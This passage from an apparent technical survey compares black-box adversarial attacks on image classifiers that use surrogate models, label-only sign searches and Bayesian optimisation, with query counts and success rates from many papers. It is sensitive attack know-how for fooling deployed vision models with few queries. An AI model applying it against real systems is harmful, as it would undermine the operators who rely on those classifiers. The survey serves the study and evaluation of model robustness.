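A surrogate can supply more directions than the gradient of its loss. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, draw a random weight between −1 and 1 for each class and follow the gradient of the weighted sum of the surrogate's class scores. They call this output diversified sampling (ODS). If $z(x)$ is the vector of scores before they become probabilities and $w$ is the vector of weights, the direction is

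$$d = \frac{\nabla_x\big(w^\top z(x)\big)}{\big\|\nabla_x\big(w^\top z(x)\big)\big\|_2}$$

ODS is meant to change the target's scores in varied ways, whereas most random changes to the pixels barely affect them. With VGG-19 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the target, the average distance between the target's outputs for different samples was 0.79 with ODS and 0.07 with Gaussian noise. A surrogate with random weights didn't produce this effect, so the directions must come from something the surrogate has learned.

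ODS also shrinks the space the attacker has to search. For small changes, an ImageNet network with 1,000 classes responds to at most 1,000 independent directions, while an Inception-v3 image has 268,203 coordinates. If the surrogate's 1,000 directions contain a share $\rho$ of the squared length of the target's gradient, a direction drawn uniformly from their span captures $\rho/1000$ on average, compared with $1/268{,}203$ for an arbitrary direction. ODS doesn't draw uniformly, but the calculation suggests that it beats arbitrary directions if $\rho$ exceeds roughly 0.4%. The surrogate's margin gradient lies in the same span, because it combines the class gradients with weights of −1 and +1 on two classes and 0 on the rest. If it has a cosine of 0.1 with the target's gradient, $\rho$ is therefore at least 1%.

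Tashiro and colleagues added ODS to SimBA, an attack that tries a step along one direction, then the opposite step, and keeps whichever raises the loss. They attacked ResNet-50 on 300 ImageNet images and drew directions from four surrogates. ODS reduced the average number of queries from 909 to 242 for untargeted attacks and from 7,114 to 3,503 for targeted ones. It also halved the median size of the change to the image.

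They then used ODS to generate RGF's directions and compared this attack, ODS-RGF, with P-RGF, using ResNet-34 as the surrogate for both. ODS helped most with targeted attacks. Under an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 0.05, targeted P-RGF succeeded on 65.3% of images, while ODS-RGF succeeded on 92.0% with less than half the queries. Untargeted attacks took an average of 88 queries with P-RGF and 74 with ODS-RGF.

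Square Attack was again strong under the $\ell_\infty$ bound, needing 60 queries for an untargeted attack, while ODS-RGF needed 78 even with four surrogates. Under $\ell_2$, Square Attack needed 647 queries and ODS-RGF needed 144. Tashiro and colleagues suspect that taking the signs of a gradient estimate loses some of its accuracy.

### GFCS: the loss gradient first, then ODS

GFCS combines the reversal with ODS. Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022), in *Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-Based Adversarial Black-Box Methods Is Easy*, presented it at ICLR as a deliberately simple attack. The name stands for "Gradient First, Coimage Second", where the coimage is the set of directions to which the surrogate responds. Each step goes as follows:

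1. Find the two classes that the target currently scores highest, and compute the gradient of the margin between them on a surrogate.
2. Step a fixed distance along that gradient and query the target. If the loss hasn't risen, try the opposite step from the same starting point.
3. If neither works, do the same with the gradient of any other surrogate not yet tried at this image.
4. When no surrogates are left, test ODS directions, each with both signs, until one raises the loss.
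5. After any successful step, start again with the loss gradients.

Unlike SWITCH, GFCS never accepts a step that lowers the loss. It can therefore get stuck, and it needs the ODS directions to escape.

Lord and colleagues attacked 2,000 correctly classified ImageNet images on each target, with ResNet-152 as the only surrogate. They used the same $\ell_2$ bound and 10,000-query limit as P-RGF's tests. Each cell below gives the median number of queries and the success rate. LeBA, which also updates its surrogate to match the target's outputs, crashed before finishing the ResNet-50 images.

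| Attack | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-RGF | 128, 99.95% | 62, 100% | 282, 99.25% |
| P-RGF, ODS-RGF's settings | 48, 99.90% | 16, 99.95% | 90, 99.00% |
| ODS-RGF | 44, 99.95% | 33, 100% | 77, 99.95% |
| SimBA-ODS, step 0.2 | 117, 99.45% | 91.5, 99.65% | 275, 95.10% |
| SimBA-ODS, step 2 | 15, 99.65% | 11, 99.90% | 36, 98.50% |
| LeBA | 8, 100% | no result | 27, 99.45% |
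| GFCS | 6, 99.90% | 4, 99.85% | 18, 98.60% |

GFCS has the lowest median query count on every target, though ODS-RGF fails less often, most clearly on Inception-v3. Much of the gap in medians comes from the older attacks' original settings. GFCS takes steps of length 2, so the fairest baseline is SimBA-ODS with the same step length. Against that baseline, trying the loss gradient first cuts the median by half or a little more, a much smaller reduction than from 117 queries to 6.

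These low query counts also depend on how large a perturbation is allowed. The bound for a VGG-16 image is about 12.3, so six steps of length 2 in a straight line almost reach it. Lord and colleagues repeated the test on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with a bound of 5. GFCS still led when few queries were allowed, but with one surrogate its final success rate was slightly lower than that of some rivals, including ODS-RGF.

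Without the ODS fallback, GFCS succeeded on only 58.55% of images on VGG-16, 75.90% on ResNet-50 and 38.25% on Inception-v3. These rates are compatible with Lord and colleagues' claim that transfer typically succeeds, because with one surrogate and no fallback, the attack ends the first time that both signs fail, even if the surrogate's gradient would have worked at every other step. In the full attack, many images needed ten queries or fewer, with little or no use of ODS. For images that needed both kinds of direction, the attack used about ten times as many queries on ODS as on loss gradients.

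More surrogates make the fallback less important. Lord and colleagues repeated the test with VGG-19, ResNet-34, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-v2 as surrogates.

| Target | One surrogate, no ODS | Four surrogates, no ODS | Four surrogates, with ODS |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 58.55% | 98.65% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.90% | 96.50% | 99.95% |
| Inception-v3 | 38.25% | 80.20% | 99.40% |

The median number of queries on Inception-v3 fell from 18 to 9. Attacks on Inception-v3 still need the fallback most, probably because none of the four surrogates is closely related to it, whereas VGG-16 and ResNet-50 each have a closely related surrogate. An attacker who knows nothing about the target's design should expect results closer to those on Inception-v3.

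In targeted attacks with four surrogates, GFCS still had a large lead over SimBA-ODS, the only other attack in that test. However, the loss gradients alone were enough for fewer than half of the 1,000 images, so most of the targeted attacks would have failed without ODS.

Lord and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could prepare good directions in advance instead of using a surrogate's gradient at the current image. They collected adversarial examples for many images, extracted the main directions in which these differ from the originals, and gave the directions to SimBA as a fixed list. SimBA did about as well with this list as with its usual wave patterns, and GFCS was far more efficient than SimBA with either. So the advantage of a surrogate seems to come from directions that fit the particular image.

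Lord and colleagues also argue that SWITCH with RGF does worse than GFCS because it returns to random sampling in the full pixel space when the surrogate fails. The TinyImageNet figures support their point that this fallback takes extra queries. But their comparison doesn't include SWITCH, and basic SWITCH doesn't estimate gradients by random sampling, so the argument doesn't show how much GFCS and basic SWITCH would differ in the same test.

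### What one query decides

SWITCH, GFCS and SignHunter all compare two loss values and keep the better image, but the answer settles a different question in each.

| Attack | What a comparison decides | If the loss doesn't rise |
|---|---|---|
| SWITCH | Whether to follow the whole surrogate gradient | Try the opposite direction, then take the better of the two |
| GFCS | Whether to follow one surrogate direction | Try the opposite direction, then a different direction |
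| SignHunter | Whether to flip one block of signs, with all other signs fixed | Restore the block and test the next one |

With a surrogate, the answer to a single query can determine a useful sign for every coordinate. If the surrogate's cosine is 0.1 or −0.1, one or two queries give the attacker about 10% of the gain from a perfect sign step. On a gradient with no spatial pattern, SignHunter would need about 5,400 queries to do as well, because it would have to finish about 2,700 blocks of an Inception-v3 image. Real gradients have a spatial pattern, so the actual gap is much smaller.

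SignHunter's advantage is that it builds on the answers to earlier queries. Take the gradient $(3, 1, 2, -1, -2, -3, 1, -1)$ from the earlier example, and suppose that a surrogate proposes the signs $(-1, +1, -1, -1, +1, -1, +1, +1)$. Their dot product with the gradient is −2. Reversing all the signs gives +2, the most that testing this vector and its reverse can achieve, although the best possible value is 14. SignHunter can correct the remaining errors one block at a time, whereas SWITCH and GFCS have to move the image and rely on the surrogate's next gradient having different errors.

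The $\ell_\infty$ results of Ma and colleagues on TinyImageNet fit this account. SWITCH's median query counts on the three targets were 73, 132 and 148, and SignHunter's were 59, 125 and 156. The two attacks needed about the same number of queries on a typical image, but SWITCH failed on 12% of images and SignHunter on 1%.

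## Choosing where the search starts and which directions it tries

P-RGF and GFCS use a surrogate to choose which direction to move from the current image. An attacker can also use a surrogate to find a better starting image or to narrow the search space, and can retrain it on the target's outputs so that it imitates the target more closely.

### Starting from a transferred example

A transferred example that fails to fool the target may still be closer to fooling it than the original image is. Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) use this idea in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*. For each image, they run PGD on several surrogates together and query the target with the result. If the target misclassifies it, the attack succeeds with one query. Otherwise, an ordinary score-based attack starts from the perturbed image and stays within $\epsilon$ of the original.

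They tried this with NES and with AutoZOOM, which also estimates gradients from random directions. The table below gives the total number of queries, including those from failed attacks, divided by the number of adversarial examples found. The last column covers only the images whose transferred example failed, so it measures the benefit of the starting point alone. Attacks on the ordinary models targeted the least likely class, and attacks on the robust model were untargeted.

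| Target | Transferred directly | Attack | Cost from the original image | Cost from the transferred example | Saving where transfer failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 62.8% | AutoZOOM | 1,610 | 282 | 76% |
| MNIST | 62.8% | NES | 3,284 | 1,000 | 59% |
| CIFAR10 | 63.6% | AutoZOOM | 1,203 | 276 | 64% |
| CIFAR10 | 63.6% | NES | 1,091 | 340 | 43% |
| ImageNet | 3.4% | AutoZOOM | 44,354 | 30,089 | 31% |
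| ImageNet | 3.4% | NES | 18,797 | 14,430 | 21% |
| CIFAR10, robust | 10.1% | AutoZOOM | 2,632 | 2,532 | 4% |
| CIFAR10, robust | 10.1% | NES | 7,371 | 7,317 | none |

On ImageNet, almost no adversarial examples transferred directly, so nearly all of the reduction in queries came from better starting points. Suya and colleagues write that the number of queries fell by at least a third for every ordinary model, but the reductions calculated from their ImageNet figures are 32% and 23%.

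They also considered using the surrogates' gradients to guide the search, but dropped the idea after finding cosines close to zero between the surrogate and target gradients on MNIST and CIFAR-10. That was probably premature, since SWITCH later did well on CIFAR-10 with average cosines of only 0.11 to 0.24. To first order, a transferred starting point also raises the target's loss only because the two gradients agree a little, so the savings in the table are evidence that this agreement is useful.

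The transferred start barely helped against the robust CIFAR10 model because the surrogates were ordinary networks. With two adversarially trained surrogates, the direct transfer rate rose from 10.1% to 40.7%, and the number of queries fell by 21% for AutoZOOM and 32% for NES. Against the ordinary model, the same two surrogates reduced AutoZOOM's queries by only 36%, compared with 77% for the ordinary surrogates. This matches what Fenaux and colleagues later found about robust surrogates. Combining all five surrogates didn't help, because the combination transferred about as well as the three ordinary ones alone. Suya and colleagues suspect that an attack on a mixed ensemble concentrates on its ordinary members, which are easier to fool.

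The "batch" in the title refers to attacking a large pool of images to get a certain number of adversarial examples, no matter which images they come from. Against the robust CIFAR10 model, the full method found ten among 1,000 images with 20.4 queries on average. An attacker who took the images in random order and searched each one exhaustively needed 24,054. Most of this difference comes from trying one transferred example per image before starting any search, which finds ten in 100.8 queries even in random order. The rest comes from sorting the images by how quickly PGD fooled the surrogates.

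On ImageNet, the sorting seems to have gained nothing in finding the first adversarial example. That took 28 queries instead of 15,046, but about 3.4 of the 100 images transferred directly, so checking them in random order should find the first after about 23.

### Populations and saliency maps

*PriSM* (Ntais and Avgerinos, 2026) uses the surrogate in two attacks. TGEA is an evolutionary search, which keeps a population of candidate images and repeatedly varies the best of them. It evolves the first population on the surrogate, without querying the target, and then continues on the target. SGSA is a version of Square Attack that uses saliency maps of the surrogate to guide squares that would otherwise be placed at random. These maps show which parts of an image most affect the surrogate's output.

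Ntais and Avgerinos report that their attacks used 30–60% fewer queries than attacks without a surrogate on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. SGSA used the fewest queries, and TGEA succeeded on the most images.

A saliency map can show where the gradient's entries are large but not which signs to use there. Knowing the locations is still valuable, because the signs matter most on the largest entries. Guidance may matter most in targeted attacks, where *RobustBlack* (2024) considers Square Attack's random search potentially inefficient. However, the surrogate that supplies the map could also have supplied signs, and a comparison with attacks that use no surrogate can't show whether saliency is the best use of one. Ntais and Avgerinos claim only that their attacks are competitive with other hybrids.

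### Searching among the surrogates' own directions

Yan, Guo and Zhang (2019), in *Subspace Attack*, limit the search to directions that surrogates provide. Their attack keeps a running estimate $\hat{g}$ of the target's gradient, as Bandits does, but replaces the random directions:

1. Pick one surrogate at random and compute its gradient $u$ at the current image.
2. Form two directions, $\hat{g} + \tau u$ and $\hat{g} - \tau u$, where $\tau$ is a small weight.
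3. Query the target a short way along each direction.
4. Add $u$ to $\hat{g}$ in proportion to the difference in loss, then move the image by the signs of $\hat{g}$.

The queries measure how much each surrogate should contribute, and with which sign. An ordinary ensemble gives every member the same weight. Suppose that $k$ surrogates have perpendicular gradients of equal length, with cosines $c_1, \dots, c_k$ to the target's gradient. The best combination then has a cosine of

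$$\sqrt{c_1^2 + \dots + c_k^2}$$

With cosines of 0.2, 0.1, 0 and −0.1, this is about 0.24, while the plain average reaches only 0.1 because the surrogate with the negative cosine cancels part of the others' contribution.

A handful of surrogates gives only a few directions to try. Yan and colleagues get more directions from each surrogate by randomly switching off some of its units or blocks of layers before computing the gradient. Adding random directions instead didn't help much.

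In untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 with $\epsilon = 0.05$, Yan and colleagues' method reduced the median number of queries from 222 with Bandits to 96, and the failure rate from 4.2% to 1.1%. Improvements were similar on two newer ImageNet networks. They also report that the method works with surrogates trained on a small dataset that shares no images with the target's training data, whereas many tests give the attacker much better surrogates.

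Bandits soon became a weak baseline, though. Subspace Attack's average of 462 queries and its failure rate are close to what Andriushchenko and colleagues measured for SignHunter on Inception-v3 with the same bound. The comparison is reasonable because Bandits performed similarly in both papers. It suggests that surrogates gave Subspace Attack no advantage over a good attack that doesn't use them.

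*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) presents BASES, an attack that searches over the weights of an ensemble of surrogate models. For each set of weights, the attacker runs a white-box attack on the surrogates' weighted loss and queries the target with the resulting image. According to Zheng and colleagues, the attacker then uses the target's output to adjust the weights. With 20 surrogates, the search has 20 dimensions instead of the 268,203 of an Inception-v3 input image.

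The paper reports that BASES fooled a wide range of models more than 90% of the time in targeted attacks, with as few as three queries. Each query tests a complete transferred example, so most of the computation runs on the attacker's own hardware. The paper lists this computation as a limitation, along with the need for a diverse ensemble. If no weighting of the surrogates produces an image that fools the target, more queries won't help.

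Adaptive weights gave the ensembles little benefit in the transfer benchmark. BASES may do better because it sets its weights using the target's outputs, which contain information that the surrogates lack.

### Learning which perturbations work

An attacker can also train a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers into a perturbation. TREMBA, which Huang and Zhang introduced in 2020, trains a generator to fool a surrogate, then queries the target to search over the generator's short input instead of the pixels. CGAttack learns a probability distribution over perturbations for a given image. It keeps some of the parameters learned from surrogates and adjusts the others using the target's outputs.

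Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, tested CGAttack with a limit of 100 queries per image. They also tested MCGAttack, a successor that trains its generator to adapt quickly to a new target. Each cell gives the success rate followed by the mean number of queries per success.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | Swin transformer |
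|---|---|---|---|
| CGAttack | 44.0%, 18 | 22.2%, 16 | 19.5%, 26 |
| MCGAttack | 82.6%, 4 | 49.4%, 30 | 23.8%, 31 |

MCGAttack needed only four queries on ResNet-50, but neither attack did well against the transformer. What a generator learns from surrogates seems to transfer poorly to a very different architecture. Training also took more than four hours for CGAttack and 19 hours for MCGAttack, and each image then took another 12 to 18 minutes. These figures come from a paper proposing a rival attack, which edits the scene instead of keeping every pixel within $\epsilon$ of its original value, so CGAttack and MCGAttack might do better when run by their own developers.

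### The surrogate's loss as a first guess

A gradient describes the surrogate's loss only near the current image, although the attacker can compute that loss anywhere. Cheng, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior*, use the surrogate's whole loss function. Their attack, P-BO, builds on Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the losses seen so far. For any untested image, the model gives a predicted loss and an uncertainty. The attack next queries the image with the highest weighted sum of the two, so it tries both promising and unexplored images.

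Ordinary Bayesian optimisation predicts a loss of zero, after rescaling, wherever it has no data. P-BO predicts the surrogate's loss $f'$, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$:

$$\mu(x) = \lambda f'(x) + \mathbf{k}(x)^\top \mathbf{K}^{-1}\big(\mathbf{y} - \lambda \mathbf{y}'\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{y}$ lists the target's losses on the images queried so far, and $\mathbf{y}'$ lists the surrogate's losses on the same images. The vector $\mathbf{k}(x)$ measures how similar $x$ is to each of those images, and the matrix $\mathbf{K}$ measures how similar they are to one another. The second term therefore corrects the surrogate's estimate for $x$ using its errors on similar images.

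Cheng, Miao and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far the attack falls short of the best image, added up over all queries. The limit is proportional to $\|f - \lambda f'\|$, where $f$ is the target's loss and the norm measures the size of a function. Suppose that $f$ and $f'$ have the same norm, and write $\rho$ for their cosine similarity as functions. Then

$$\|f - f'\|^2 = 2(1-\rho)\,\|f\|^2, \qquad \min_\lambda \|f - \lambda f'\|^2 = (1-\rho^2)\,\|f\|^2$$

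At full weight ($\lambda = 1$), the surrogate improves the limit only if $\rho$ is above 0.5, but at the best weight ($\lambda = \rho$) it never makes the limit worse. Because $\rho$ is unknown, P-BO uses the $\lambda$ that best explains the observed losses.

The next table shows untargeted attacks under an $\ell_\infty$ bound with at most 1,000 queries per image. The first column of results is for CIFAR-10 and the others are for ImageNet. Each cell gives the success rate and the mean number of queries per success.

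| Attack | ResNet-50 (CIFAR-10) | Inception-v3 | MobileNet-v2 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SignHunter | 84.4%, 267 | 80.3%, 223 | 81.7%, 252 | 73.0%, 212 |
| Square Attack | 94.2%, 206 | 76.8%, 194 | 97.8%, 95 | 71.0%, 188 |
| P-RGF | 98.4%, 55 | 72.9%, 186 | 84.9%, 159 | 52.7%, 222 |
| Bayesian optimisation, no surrogate | 99.6%, 83 | 89.2%, 169 | 97.8%, 133 | 77.5%, 219 |
| P-BO, $\lambda = 1$ | 99.9%, 16 | 60.8%, 186 | 78.7%, 136 | 43.9%, 223 |
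| P-BO, fitted $\lambda$ | 100%, 15 | 91.4%, 115 | 98.7%, 95 | 83.6%, 189 |

On ImageNet, using the surrogate at full weight was worse than using no surrogate. The fitted weights agree with the calculation above. P-BO rescales both losses to a similar range, so $\lambda$ roughly estimates $\rho$, and by the fifth round $\lambda$ was about 0.8 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.4 on ImageNet.

The surrogate's own contribution is the difference between the last row and the row for Bayesian optimisation without a surrogate, which on Inception-v3 is two percentage points and 54 queries. When Cheng, Miao and colleagues also reduced the number of dimensions in the search, the difference shrank to 0.3 points and 23 queries. The gains from a surrogate and from tiles overlapped in a similar way in P-RGF.

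P-BO begins with ten random queries, and its median on CIFAR-10 was 11 queries. At least half of the successful attacks therefore needed no more than the first image that P-BO chose with the surrogate's help. P-BO had so little data from the target by then that its choice depended heavily on the surrogate's loss, so an ordinary transferred example might have fooled the target with a single query.

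P-BO also helped against adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models when the surrogate was adversarially trained too. Against one of them, it succeeded on 36.2% of images, compared with 26.1% for Bayesian optimisation without a surrogate and 13.2% for Square Attack. *Black-Box Bayesian Adversarial Attack with Transferable Priors* describes an attack that also combines Bayesian optimisation with transfer but searches a compressed space instead of the image itself.

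### Retraining the surrogate on the target's answers

The attacks described so far assume the attacker already has a surrogate. Substitute training, an older method, uses queries to build one. Papernot and colleagues used the target to label a set of images, trained a substitute on the labels, and added new images that crossed the substitute's own decision boundaries. Suya and colleagues note that this takes many queries, even with later improvements, and that it had worked only on very small datasets.

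A score-based attack produces labelled images as it runs, so an attacker could use them to retrain the surrogates without making extra queries. Suya and colleagues tried this during their hybrid attacks. On MNIST, retraining raised the transfer rate from 60.6% to 74.7% and reduced the number of queries AutoZOOM needed from 282 to 194. On CIFAR10, however, it lowered the transfer rate from 65.6% to 19.7% and increased the number of queries from 276 to 459.

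Suya and colleagues suspect that the images from an attack are too similar to one another to train a CIFAR10 model well. The surrogates may also have forgotten much of what they had learned, because retraining began with only the 1,000 images under attack, whereas CIFAR10 has 50,000 training images. Mixing in ordinary training images would test this, and the researchers suggest something similar.

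In the tests by Lord and colleagues, LeBA's updates to its surrogate brought no clear saving over GFCS, which leaves its surrogate fixed.

Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, retrain a surrogate for each image and claim a guarantee of success within a fixed number of rounds. Their attack can use scores or only labels:

1. Ask the target to label about 300 images that resemble the one under attack, and train a small surrogate on the answers.
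2. Run MI-FGSM on the surrogate, and query the target with the result.
3. Stop if the target gives the same wrong class as the surrogate.
4. Otherwise, add the image and the target's answer to the training set. Shrink the search region to a smaller neighbourhood of that image, retrain the surrogate and go back to step 2.

Each new neighbourhood has a radius of $t$ times the distance between the last two candidates, with $t = 0.99$ in the experiments. The guarantee rests on three assumptions:

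- The surrogate learns the target's answer for every training image with some confidence, meaning that half the gap between its top two class probabilities exceeds a constant $\nu$.
- No class probability changes by more than $\gamma$ per unit of $\ell_\infty$ distance.
- The white-box attack fools every retrained surrogate, inside a region that keeps shrinking.

If the first region has radius $\delta$, the proof applies from the round $j$ at which

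$$t^{\,j-1}\,\delta \le \frac{\nu}{\gamma}$$

By then, the new candidate is so close to the previous one that the surrogate must put both in the same class. The surrogate has also learned the target's answer for the previous candidate. So if the new candidate fools the surrogate, the target must already have misclassified the previous one. If the target classified the previous one correctly, the surrogate classifies the whole remaining region correctly, and the third assumption fails.

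The result therefore depends mostly on the third assumption. It cannot hold for any target that is robust throughout the region, because the region then contains no adversarial example. An attacker can verify this assumption only by running the attack and seeing whether it keeps succeeding, although Chistyakova and Pautov call the assumptions about the surrogate practically verifiable.

The guarantee also applies only after many rounds. If a change of 2/255 to the original image can fool even one of the surrogates, $\nu/\gamma$ must be below 2/255. With $\delta = 0.125$ and $t = 0.99$, meeting the condition then takes more than 275 rounds. The ImageNet experiments allowed 500 queries, but the initial labels used about 300, leaving about 200, and each round tested ten candidates, so the guarantee probably never applied to these experiments.

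The empirical results are also hard to judge. With access to scores and a limit of 500 queries, the attack succeeded on all 100 images against a ViT-B, compared with 26% for Square Attack. The Square Attack figure looks too low, since Cheng, Miao and colleagues measured 71.0% on the same architecture, with a median of 74 queries. Against ResNet-50 with labels only, the average $\ell_\infty$ distance was 0.153, above the stated radius of 0.125. The table may use a pixel scale twice as wide, because it lists 0.250 for Square Attack, which ran with a bound of 32/255, or about 0.125.

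### Starting SignHunter from a surrogate's signs

An attacker could start SignHunter from the signs of a surrogate's gradient or of a finished transferred perturbation. Suya and colleagues expected better starting points to help most attacks but didn't test SignHunter. An arXiv search found no published test of this combination, but it may have missed one. The analysis below is theoretical and original to this report.

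The attacker should first use one query to score the starting vector. In the pseudocode of Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, the search has no earlier loss to compare with the loss after its first flip, so it always accepts that flip. This is harmless when the starting vector is arbitrary, but it would reverse a good guess from a surrogate. Once the attacker has scored the starting vector, the first flip becomes the same test that SWITCH uses to decide whether to reverse the surrogate's direction.

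If the surrogate gives the signs $(+,+,+,+,-,-,+,+)$ for the earlier gradient $(3, 1, 2, -1, -2, -3, 1, -1)$, only the fourth and eighth are wrong, and the value starts at 10 out of a possible 14.

| Block length | Value after each flip in turn | Flips kept | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −10 | none | 10 |
| 4 | 0, 0 | none | 10 |
| 2 | 2, 8, 0, 10 | 4th (a tie) | 10 |
| 1 | 4, 8, 6, 12, 8, 6, 14, 12 | 4th and 7th | 14 |

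The seven coarse flips add nothing, because no block contributes a negative amount. The search reaches 14 on its fifteenth query, as it did from a start of all +1. If the attacker skips the coarse flips and flips only single coordinates, the search takes nine queries.

The same thing should happen on a large image if the surrogate's errors have no spatial pattern. Suppose that the gradient entries are normally distributed and that the surrogate has a cosine of $c$. After SignHunter has tried every block of length $B$, its expected share of the maximum gain is approximately

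$$\frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sqrt{B}} + c\,\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{z}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad z = c\,\sqrt{\frac{2B}{\pi}}$$

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1. For $c = 0$ this reduces to $1/\sqrt{B}$, the earlier result for a gradient with no pattern. For an Inception-v3 image, it gives the following shares.

| Blocks finished | Queries, about | Start with no information | Surrogate start, $c = 0.1$ |
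|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0% | 10.0% |
| 512 | 1,000 | 4.4% | 10.1% |
| 2,048 | 4,100 | 8.7% | 12.2% |
| 4,096 | 8,200 | 12.4% | 14.8% |

After a surrogate start, the first thousand flips gain almost nothing, because the surrogate's correct signs nearly always outweigh its errors in a long block and the flip fails. Flips start to help when the block length $B$ falls to around $1/c^2$, or 100 coordinates here. The share depends only on the length of the finished blocks, so an attacker who began with blocks of about 65 coordinates would reach 14.8% with half the queries, but the first thousand of those queries would add only about 1.2 percentage points. SWITCH can move the image and get another 10% from the surrogate with one or two queries.

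The combination looks much better if the surrogate's errors cluster. Suppose its cosine is 0.2 on the top half of the image and −0.2 on the bottom half, with equally large gradient entries in both. Its overall cosine is zero, so reversing the whole vector gains nothing. SignHunter would flip the bottom half and reach a share of 20% within four queries. Each flip also preserves the surrogate's pattern inside the block, as pattern-preserving label-only searches do. The published cosines are single numbers for whole images or averages over many, so we can't tell from them how often a surrogate is right about one region and wrong about another.

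## Flipping blocks of signs when only the label is returned

A label-only attacker can't run SignHunter as it stands, because most flips change the loss without changing the label. The attacker can instead measure how far the image has to move along a sign vector before the label changes, and keep a flip that shortens this distance.

### The distance to the boundary

Write $F(x)$ for the class that the target returns and $s$ for a vector of +1 and −1 entries. The boundary distance along $s$ is

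$$b(s) = \min\{\, r > 0 : F(x + r s) \neq y \,\}$$

Moving along $s$ changes every coordinate by the same amount $r$, so the attack succeeds under an $\ell_\infty$ bound of $\epsilon$ when $b(s) \le \epsilon$.

If the target is linear around the image, the boundary distance ranks sign vectors exactly as SignHunter's loss does. Suppose that the correct class leads by a margin $m$, and take the loss to be minus the margin, with gradient $g$. The margin then reaches zero at

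$$b(s) = \frac{m}{\sum_i s_i g_i}$$

provided the sum is positive. With the gradient $(3, 1, 2, -1, -2, -3, 1, -1)$ from the SignHunter example and a margin of 1.4, the best sign vector has a value of 14 and reaches the boundary at 0.10. A vector with a value of 10 reaches it at 0.14.

With one query at distance $r$, the attacker learns only whether the label has changed there. To measure $b(s)$, the attacker runs a binary search, repeatedly halving the interval that contains the boundary. Starting from the full pixel range of 0 to 1, it takes ten queries to narrow the interval to 0.001. RayS, the first attack below, instead measures the Euclidean length of the change, which can reach 388 for a 224 by 224 colour image. Narrowing that to 0.001 takes 19 queries and determines the change in each pixel value to within three millionths of the range, far finer than the smallest step in an 8-bit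 image, which is about 0.004. SignHunter, by comparison, needs one query to evaluate a flip.

### RayS and the one-query check

Chen and Gu (2020), in *RayS*, avoid most of these searches. Their attack keeps the best sign vector so far and its boundary distance, and tries flips in the same order as SignHunter. For each flip it does the following:

1. Query the flipped vector at the current best distance.
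2. If the target still gives the correct class, undo the flip.
3. If the label is wrong, run a binary search for the new, shorter distance and keep the flip.

RayS uses a single query to reject a flip. This check relies on the label staying wrong beyond the boundary. If the label becomes correct again farther out, RayS may reject a vector that crosses the boundary sooner than the current one.

Chen and Gu prove that, with enough queries, a version of the attack that flips one sign at a time ends at a vector that no single flip can improve. For a linear target, that vector consists of the gradient's signs. A real network may have better vectors that are several flips away.

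In untargeted attacks with $\epsilon = 0.05$ and up to 10,000 queries, RayS succeeded on 99.8% of images on ResNet-50 and 98.9% on Inception-v3, using an average of 574 and 748 queries respectively. Sign-OPT, which estimates how the boundary distance changes along random directions, succeeded on 36.0% and 39.9%. HopSkipJump, which estimates the gradient at the boundary, succeeded on 19.9% and 23.7%. The test favoured RayS because the other two attacks were designed mainly for $\ell_2$ bounds.

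Losing the scores moderately increased the number of queries needed. With the same bound, RayS needed about 4.4 times as many queries as SignHunter on ResNet-50 and 1.6 times as many on Inception-v3. The SignHunter figures come from a separate experiment by Andriushchenko and colleagues.

On some defended models, RayS did better than attacks that had far more information. The table shows the accuracy of five CIFAR10 classifiers after each attack, all trained with variants of adversarial training. The bound was 0.031, and the attacks that use queries could make up to 40,000.

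| Training method | White-box PGD, 100 steps | SignHunter | Square Attack | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 50.6% | 50.9% | 52.7% | 54.0% |
| TRADES | 56.3% | 56.1% | 56.1% | 57.3% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.1% | 61.9% | 58.2% | 42.5% |
| Feature scattering | 70.4% | 67.3% | 55.3% | 44.5% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 75.3% | 73.6% | 69.0% | 46.9% |

On the first two models RayS was slightly weaker than the other attacks, as expected. On the last three it lowered accuracy much further, so those models were less robust than they had appeared under the other attacks. Chen and Gu attribute this to the loss functions. Cross-entropy loss depends only on the correct class's probability, so two images can have the same loss even when one is much closer to another class. Distance to the decision boundary does reflect this difference. White-box PGD with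 a margin loss did better than ordinary PGD on feature scattering (54.8%) and adversarial interpolation (68.9%), but RayS was still clearly stronger.

### ADBA compares two flips at one distance

RayS still runs a binary search whenever it accepts a flip. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) replaces the search with a comparison. The attack starts with every sign at +1 and a distance of 1, which turns the whole image white. It then flips two neighbouring blocks separately and tests both resulting vectors at $r$, the shortest distance that has worked so far.

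- If neither vector changes the label at $r$, ADBA keeps the current one.
- If only one changes it, ADBA switches to that vector.
- If both change it, ADBA tries $r/2$ and keeps adjusting the distance by halving until only one vector changes the label. It switches to that vector and lowers $r$ to the distance that separated them.

A variant called ADBA-md sets each test distance at the median of the typical distribution of boundary distances instead of at the midpoint. Wang and colleagues report that it needs four queries on average to tell two vectors apart, which matches a short calculation. Two independently drawn vectors fall on opposite sides of the median half the time, so the attacker needs two rounds on average, each with two queries.

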